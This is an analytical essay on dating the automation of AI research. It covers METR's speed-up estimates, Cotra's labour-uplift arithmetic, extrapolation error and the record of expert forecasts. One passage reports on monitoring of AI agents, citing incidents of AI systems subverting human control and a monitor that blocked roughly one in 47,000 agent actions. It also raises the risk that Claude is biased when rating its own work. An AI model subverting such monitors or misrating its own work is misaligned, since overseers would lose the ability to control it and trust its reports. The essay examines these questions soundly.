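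Anthropic's safety policy also has a formal threshold at a factor of two, which is met when the company observes or expects that AI has doubled the speed of progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the factor was "not yet" 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company called it plausible that it was already above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. "Less than two" was literally true of that indicator, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet"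 the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. From her reading of METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger uplift for the researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. The two multiply, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and compute growth has not sped up, algorithms must supply all of the extra growth. For total growth to double from 2 units to 4 while compute's contribution stays at 1, the contribution from algorithms must triple from 1 to 3. Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

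Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the compute unchanged, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.

Third, ideas get harder to find. After several months of faster progress, the easier improvements have been made, and keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings Cotra's estimate of the uplift to perhaps 10. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is worth more than ten colleagues, because people in a team have to wait for one another.

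She calls the figure very uncertain, and the formula shows why. Here are the first two steps for different values of METR's estimate, with algorithms and compute contributing equally at the start and AI responsible for the whole speed-up:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of algorithms | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 thus becomes about 3 to 25. The uplift also depends on the weight given to labour. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift is about 16 when labour has a weight of one third, 6 when labour and experiments count equally, and 4 when labour has a weight of two thirds.

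Cotra notes that her figure of 10 lines up surprisingly well with the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The match is mildly encouraging, but her calculation can produce anything from 3 to 25, so it would have matched most answers the staff could have given.

### More dates from the same evidence

METR's estimate also led the AI Futures Project to run several new calculations. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that, AI alone has sped up progress by about 1.7 times, a figure to which the project's own model had given very little chance. Lifland and colleagues then dated SAR in these ways:

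| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight line for "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential for self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
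| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The project warned that its modelling might contain errors because it had published quickly. The dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028, which is narrow for this kind of forecast, but the methods aren't independent. They rely on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's index, or on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves, so a mistake in any one of these would affect several rows. The last method also gives later dates if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs.

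### Claude as its own examiner

The obvious objection to the index is that Claude rates its own share of the work. According to Globaia, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Claude chose the same level as the employee in 59% of cases and differed by more than one level in 3%. Two employees rating the same task chose the same level in 35% of cases. So the ratings aren't arbitrary, and replacing Claude with a single employee would not obviously improve them.

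But even an error of one level matters, because the headline figure depends on the boundary between two neighbouring levels. In August at least 64% of the work was in the category just below "AI leads". If Claude had mistakenly put an amount equal to a tenth of that work in the higher category, the true share of AI-led work would be about 20%. Assuming that February's figure was right, the straight line would then reach 90% in summer 2028, more than seven months later than it does with the reported figure. The agreement figures don't show whether Claude's errors tend to be in one direction.

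The list of tasks could also bias the trend. Anthropic took the list from July 2026, when AI was already doing a lot. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for work that would not have happened otherwise, such as long-postponed repairs. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. If the list includes such jobs, the share of AI-led work will look higher than it would on a list from 2025. An advantage of a fixed list is that the mix of tasks can't change from month to month, as it did in the Claude Code logs.

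Even if all the ratings are right, they describe one company over a short period. METR's ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Either Anthropic was catching up in 2025, so that its trend exaggerates the acceleration, or other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, which would make 1.4 too low. It will be hard to tell which until other companies publish similar data.

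### Compute and organisations

Some economists expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of faster researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the strongest version of this view is now ruled out, because progress has roughly doubled even though labour has sped up and compute has not. This conclusion depends on METR being right about the cause. He still finds a milder version plausible, in which the shortage starts to limit progress later. Cotra's square-root formula has no such limit, because in it enough labour can always make up for missing experiments.

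METR saw no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times and may have missed some. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson moved strongly towards an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards the idea that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. His position seems about right given what is public.

Another objection is that slow organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. This objection is stronger for hospitals and ministries than for Anthropic, where Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it in six months. Still, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Lorica also points out that it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex work, since much of the evidence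 comes from tasks with clear answers.

An SAR date in late 2027 is therefore a reasonable reading of Anthropic's records, but it assumes AI will improve as fast at research judgement as it has at coding. The records are almost no help in estimating when the effects would be noticeable in the rest of the economy.

### What better records would contain

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that what the public knows about how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, that most existing data are test scores, which may not reflect how much AI does in practice. They propose other measures for companies and independent groups to track.

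One useful measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. If AI is replacing researchers, this share should rise, and accountants can check it without asking Claude. The share also rises when chips get more expensive, so it would need careful interpretation. Another useful measure is how researchers spend their time. If they still spend half the week choosing and interpreting experiments, faster coding can at most halve the time a project takes. Such records could have helped to distinguish between METR's two explanations for the eightfold increase in code.

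Chan and colleagues also want counts of incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, and evidence on whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic has begun to measure both. In August 2026, its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 actions by its agents before they ran. In one week of July, safety work accounted for 6% of the computing power used for research and development, and 12% of the computing power AI used when doing the research itself. A single week can't show a trend, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned outside check of how it divides this computing power before METR had reached a conclusion.

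A direct test would be the most useful addition for dating SAR. Each quarter, a company could randomly choose a few research projects and let AI run them from the choice of question to the final result. One group of people would run similar projects with AI, and another would work without it. The group without AI would be expensive and, as METR found, hard to recruit. But the definition of SAR depends on comparing AI alone with people alone, and outsiders could judge the results without knowing who had produced them. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access to its data, so someone independent could run the test.

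## How uncertain is a calculated year?

The methods behind the SAR dates share their data, so the spread between those dates is a poor measure of their error. Simple arithmetic and tests on other technologies, which are better guides, suggest an error of roughly half a year to a year for an AI milestone about a year away, provided that the forecaster picked the right curve and the pace doesn't change. Otherwise, the date can be off by many years, and published margins of error seldom cover that.

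### From an error in the data to an error in the date

If the trend is a straight line, an error in the current value or the threshold shifts the calculated date by the error divided by the slope, however far away the threshold is. The insurer was six minutes from its threshold and closing the gap by 1.5 minutes a year, so an error of half a minute would shift the date by four months.

An error in the slope adds or removes more years when the wait is longer. If checking times really fall by 1.2 minutes a year, the insurer waits five years instead of four. If checking times still had 12 minutes to fall, the same error would add two years.

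Errors in the slope also have lopsided effects, because the calculation divides by the slope. If the insurer knows only that its slope is between one and two minutes a year, the wait could be anywhere from three to six years. The milestone may therefore come one year earlier than calculated or two years later.

A single bad data point often distorts both the slope and the remaining distance to the milestone. If Translated's rounded averages were really 3.45 and 2.05 seconds per word, the calculated date would be seven months later, with about four months due to the gentler slope and three to the extra distance.

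For an exponential trend, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. If the current level is wrong by a factor f, the date moves by

doubling time × log2(f)

ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by just over four months at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues measured. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by the same factor, from 12 hours to a little over five, when METR left out the public tasks and allowed for noise in the human times. At that rate of doubling, even a tenfold error would move the date by only a year.

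An error in the doubling time works like an error in the slope, so its effect depends on how many doublings are left. METR's trend from 2023 on had a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. Here is how much that interval adds to the uncertainty about the month-long task, compared with the interval for the newest model's horizon:

| Newest model | Horizon in hours (95% interval) | Doublings left | Spread due to horizon | Spread due to doubling time |
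|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 (0.5–1.8) | 7.4 | 7 months | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 (2.8–12) | 5.0 | 9 months | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 (8.5–55) | 3.4 | 12 months | 6 months |

(At 3.6 months per doubling, the 2.7 doublings between 8.5 and 55 hours take about ten months instead of 12.)

METR has argued that the slope of the trend matters more than any one model's horizon, which is right for distant milestones. In early 2025, uncertainty about the doubling time affected the calculated year nearly twice as much as uncertainty about the trend's level. By spring 2026, uncertainty about the level mattered more for the month-long task, partly because the threshold was closer and partly because METR was running out of hard tasks. For a task that takes a person a year, both uncertainties would still have mattered about equally.

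The table somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the level, because a forecaster who starts from the fitted line, as METR does, averages out some of the errors in the measurements of single models. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share, such as overestimates of how long tasks take humans.

### Testing the method on the past

METR's intervals show how precisely it has measured past progress. They do not include the chance that progress next year will be faster or slower than usual. A forecaster can estimate this by hindcasting, which means making a forecast with only the data available at an earlier date and comparing it with what happened.

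Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. They modelled each one as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, the drift μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, a bad year sets back the forecast for every later year, because each year's change starts from where the last year ended. With an ordinary trend line, the technology is instead expected to return to the line after a bad year.

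For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error in y is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The term τ²/m comes from estimating the drift on a limited record. It shrinks as the record gets longer, but the error from future shocks would remain even with unlimited data. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K on the same record.

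Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of costs. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because years of fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for these runs matched the errors well. Longer records gave better forecasts. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

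The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy because it leaves out technologies that a forecaster in 1975 could not have known to leave out. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs did not fall significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which got more expensive.

Solar panels make a good example. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt. Over 33 years its price had fallen by about 10% a year (μ = −0.10), with K = 0.15. At that rate the price drops to a third in ln(3) / 0.10 = 11 years, so the calculated year is 2024. The expected squared error for τ = 11 is

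0.15² × 32/30 × (11 + 121/33) = 0.35

and its square root is 0.59. On the logarithmic scale this means a price that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.8. Dividing 0.59 by the drift of 0.10 a year turns it into a date error of about six years either way, or eight years with the allowance for runs of good and bad years. That is a lot for a forecast based on 33 years of fairly regular data.

AI's trend is far steeper, so the same formula gives a much smaller error in the date. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon grows tenfold a year, which is a drift of 2.3. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies were also noisier. They fitted this relationship in two ways, and at AI's pace the two fits put K at about 0.8 and 0.4 times the drift. Assume that AI follows the same pattern, that the record has seven yearly changes (2019 to 2026), and that someone made the forecast in spring 2026,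 a year before the calculated date. The correction fraction drops out because the estimate of K comes from other technologies, and the typical error is

√(1 + 1/7) × 0.4 to 0.8 = 0.4 to 0.8 years

or about five to ten months. This is a rough figure. AI's drift is nearly three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds that far out.

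Assuming seven years is also generous, because the doubling time of 3.6 months describes recent models. A record that starts in 2023 has only three yearly changes, and at m = 3 the formula divides by zero. A forecaster who discards the older data because the pace has changed loses most of the data needed to estimate the error. Quarterly steps would give more data points, but neighbouring quarters are unlikely to be independent.

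METR's first forecast is now old enough to check in the same way. At seven months per doubling, the 56-minute horizon of March 2025 should have grown to just under four hours by May 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the forecast was too low by a factor of more than four, or about two doublings. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR had also noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. That pace gives a horizon of 6.5 to 24 hours, a range that includes 16 hours. The short record therefore gave a better forecast than the long one, contrary to what Farmer and Lafond found for most technologies. This is only one case, but it shows that a forecast based on the whole record can be much too low when the pace rises.

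### The wrong curve

A confidence interval assumes that the chosen curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2, fitted four curves to the same data, and all four fitted about equally well. The plain exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, with a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033. A curve that bends upwards reached it in December 2029, with an interval from July 2028 to March 2032. Each curve's best estimate lies outside the other's interval, so either interval alone understates the uncertainty. A third, more flexible curve gave June 2030, and the fourth, which has a ceiling, almost never reached that horizon.

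For a month-long task, the exponential and the upward-bending curve gave dates only ten months apart. Both dates were later than spring 2027, but the data did not include the models of 2026. The data counted against a gradual slowdown, at least with the flexible curve. Since then, METR's doubling time has fallen from 131 days to about 110 days (3.6 months). This mildly favours the curves that bend upwards, though METR also changed its tasks.

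In the AI Futures Model, the parameter that can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050 sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A simplified calculation shows how one number can do so much. Suppose that a milestone is 15 doublings away, that the next doubling takes four months, and that each one after it takes r times as long as the last:

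| r | First 3 doublings | All 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 32 months |
| 1 (plain exponential) | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.1 | 13.2 months | 127 months |

After a year of observations, the extreme cases are less than two and a half months apart, a gap that is easy to miss when the estimate of a model's horizon may be off by a factor of two. By the last doubling, the gap is almost eight years.

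One argument for a value of r below 1 is that AGI should be able to finish a task of any length, which means an infinite time horizon, and a plain exponential never reaches infinity. With r = 0.9, all the remaining doublings, however many, fit into 40 months. METR finds the argument good but notes that it doesn't show how sharply or when the curve will bend.

One response is to build a model without the troublesome parameter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model that doesn't use time horizons and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Only two of the eight change the predicted date much: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much more capable AI must become to automate the next share of the work. The predicted date falls after 2036 only if both are unfavourable.

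This is a useful check, and the two models broadly agree. But the new model is stable partly because it assumes that growth can't be faster than exponential unless the inputs themselves grow that fast. This excludes the possibility that moved the other model's date by 22 years. The note acknowledges this and calls the assumption conservative. It also says that the model probably can't be tested against an earlier period, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

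### A singularity at the edge of the search range

Some forecasters fit a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a definite date:

x(t) = k / (ts − t) + c

The date ts is then "the singularity". The half-joking blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* shows what can go wrong. It fitted hyperbolas with a shared ts to five measures of AI progress, including test scores, the price of computing and the share of code written by AI. A computer tried many dates and kept the one that gave the best fit.

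The best fit was always the latest date on the list. When ts is far away, the hyperbola is almost a straight line over the years with data, and a straight line fits most noisy series reasonably well. The calculated year of the singularity is therefore just the last year included in the search, whether that is 2060 or 2100.

The blogger then looked for a best-fitting date in each of the five series separately. Only the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI had one. Another series, on the share of code, had two data points, which a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers fits perfectly for any date. The singularity date calculated from the paper counts was a Tuesday in 2034, given to the millisecond. When a reader pointed out that three of the test scores were wrong, the blogger corrected them, but the date didn't change because the test scores had never influenced it.

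*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also tried a curve with a singularity, on METR's results, and got a similar result. It started with a range of plausible dates and used the data to narrow it, but the range hardly changed because the data contained almost no information about the date. METR itself had compared curves in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

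### When the pace or the yardstick changes

Extrapolating also means assuming that whatever drove progress will continue to drive it. Suppose that someone in October 2025 calculated a wait of four years for some milestone at Anthropic, ending in October 2029. METR has since estimated that the pace has doubled. If the new pace lasts, the wait is two years and the date is October 2027. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace gives dates from February 2027 to November 2028. All of these are earlier than the original date, and no interval fitted to data from before October 2025 would have allowed for such a change.

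Hindcasting accounts for abrupt changes of pace better than a fitted interval does. Several of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied had such breaks, and the forecast errors they measured include the errors those breaks caused. They concluded that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. But breaks may be larger in AI than in their data, because AI, unlike a solar panel, has begun to help design its own successor.

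The pace could also drop. *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reasoning is sensible, since spending on one part of a budget can't grow faster than the whole budget forever. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

Modellers can misjudge such changes too. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its date for full coding automation, largely because it had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Within a year, METR's estimate of that help was higher than was likely under the new model.

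The measurement itself can also change. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, with no change to the model. At the current pace, horizons take a little over two months to grow that much. It is also unclear what very long horizons mean. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. METR's data can't answer this, because none of its tasks include feedback from a person along the way.

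The largest gap may be between the test and the real work it stands for. When Naam compared the same models on both scales, horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, at 80% success. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecast year for real work by a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half, without changing the doubling time. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the doubling time would also be wrong for real work. His evidence for growth at OpenAI covers only June to October, which is too short a period to estimate the rate.

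### What to publish with the year

A reader needs the following to judge a calculated year:

- The milestone, the proxy measure and the threshold, defined precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether the milestone has arrived, and the date of the forecast.
- Every data point, with a list of what the forecaster left out and why. A chart isn't enough.
- The current value and the slope or doubling time, each with an interval, so that anyone can redo the sum.
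- The date under at least one other curve that fits about as well.
- The date with the data starting a few years earlier or later.
- A hindcast, showing what the same method would have predicted a year or two ago and how far off it would have been. If that is impossible, the forecaster should explain why.
- The search range or starting assumptions behind any fitted "singularity", and the result with a wider range.
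- A 10% and a 90% date as well as the median, with a note on which errors they include. Most intervals leave out a wrong curve and a change of pace.
- Old and new values side by side whenever the test or the definition changes.
- A result that would count against the forecast before the year arrives. For Translated's straight line, an average still at 1.4 seconds per word at the end of 2026 would be one.

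## How accurate are experts who predict from judgement?

A forecast made from judgement has no data series or fitted curve for outsiders to check, so they can only look at how accurate such forecasts have been in the past. The record is poor, with errors in both directions. Some early researchers predicted human-level AI by dates that passed without it, while most forecasters since 2021 have expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did. The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades.

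### Ninety-five old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer to a survey. If a predictor dated only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

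This coding can create differences that the predictors did not intend. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" may be coded as dates 50 years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Gaps of 50 years between experts' dates were common. Even so, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Predicting AI in about 20 years is convenient because it makes the work seem relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong during one's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' cluster weak evidence of a preference for such dates. That seems right, because if people had spread their dates evenly over the next 50 years, 20% would have fallen in any ten-year window.

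They found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) misread a spreadsheet in reaching their most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like laypeople's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of, for example, a model or an argument, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were counted as both experts and laypeople. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake in a post of the same title, adding that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

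Armstrong then counted again, with the predictors sorted by what they did:

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and the cluster comes mostly from futurists and people who work on AGI. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, so this 18-year gap doesn't show that working on AGI gives people better information.

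People who volunteer a prediction aren't typical of their field either. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, though the comparison is rough. Early predictions may show the same difference. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the 63 responses to an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie were apparently more pessimistic than six public statements from before 1980. The famous failed predictions therefore make the field look more overconfident than it was.

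### Thousands of researchers, two wordings

A survey can reach people who would never make a public prediction. The largest series of surveys began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers answered, 21% of those contacted at two leading conferences. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had recently published at six venues. They offered $50 and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

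They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about "full automation of labour", reached when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, to which the researchers fitted a curve, and the average of these curves gave the dates:

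| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The larger sample doesn't explain the shift, since researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

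Answers to the survey's narrower questions changed far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. It is hard to see what new evidence could bring the individual tasks one year closer and the general milestone 13 years closer. The change in answers to the general question may reflect a change of mood as much as a change of evidence.

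The last two columns describe nearly the same event, yet their dates have been more than 60 years apart in all three rounds. Grace and colleagues suggest several causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem harder.

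Splitting the respondents at random gave a cleaner test of wording. Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years, while the other half were given years and asked for the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so the researchers weighted them equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines dates of roughly 2040 and 2057, and depends partly on the choice of weights.

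### The newest figures

The most recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts take the surveys seriously, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

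The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AGI will arrive. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

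The condition matters, because a reader could easily take 2050 for an ordinary median. Multiplying by the 80% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't have to combine so neatly.)

The panel's date of 2050 is three years later than the 2023 survey's 2047, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. But waiting for most of a panel to agree may add years, and the two groups of experts are different, so the comparison can't show that researchers have become more cautious. Among LEAP participants who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

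LEAP has also had trouble with wording. It asked panellists what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But if everyone expects a 70–30 vote, the scenario with 70% is almost certain to win. The Institute revised its text after critics explained the error (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*). *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), by one of those critics, also describes a 2023 study by the Institute, in which the median estimate of the odds of human extinction changed by a factor of 750,000 when the question asked for "1 in X", with examples of rare events, instead of a percentage. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the first problem because it asks for the chance of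 a majority, but the answers may still depend on the format in which it asks for that chance.

### Forecasts that have come due

Dates like 2050 won't be testable for a long time, but some shorter forecasts are. The 2022 tournament that supplied alternative inputs for Epoch AI's Direct Approach, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

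| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate. But the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate.

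The tournament's forecasters also greatly overestimated progress in some other technologies, so their low forecasts for AI don't reflect a general tendency to underestimate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 and 0.32 million tonnes that year, respectively, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

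Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the whole group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

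Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had found the same underestimation in a contest in mid-2021. His forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% a year later, but it was 50%. In his contest for 2023, the forecasters again expected too little progress, and AI experts expected even less, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). So experts did better than skilled forecasters in one competition and worse in another.

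LEAP's first results look similar. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That matched the median forecast for 2030 five years early, but it overstates the progress. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and according to a note under the post, four earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, a 95% interval around 33% runs from about 15% to 58%.

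In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026 (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

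Alpöge guided the search, so this counts under LEAP's wording but perhaps not under a strict reading of the 2023 question. The event happened before 2040, so LEAP's 60% wasn't wrong in itself. But if the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 8% by November 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined one exception, a survey whose median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were mostly right. The respondents, whom Epoch AI loosely describes as junior AI professionals, expected fast progress, and half of them thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

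### Ninety per cent of the code

People inside AI companies sometimes predict milestones too early. On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The deadline for the 90% prediction was therefore September 2025. He didn't specify whose code he meant.

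As a prediction about all software, it was wrong by a wide margin. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the functions contributed from the United States at the end of 2024, and less in the other countries they studied. Google put its own share at over 30% in April 2025 and at about half in early 2026. If a company that builds leading models was at about half in early 2026, the whole world can't have been at 90% in September 2025.

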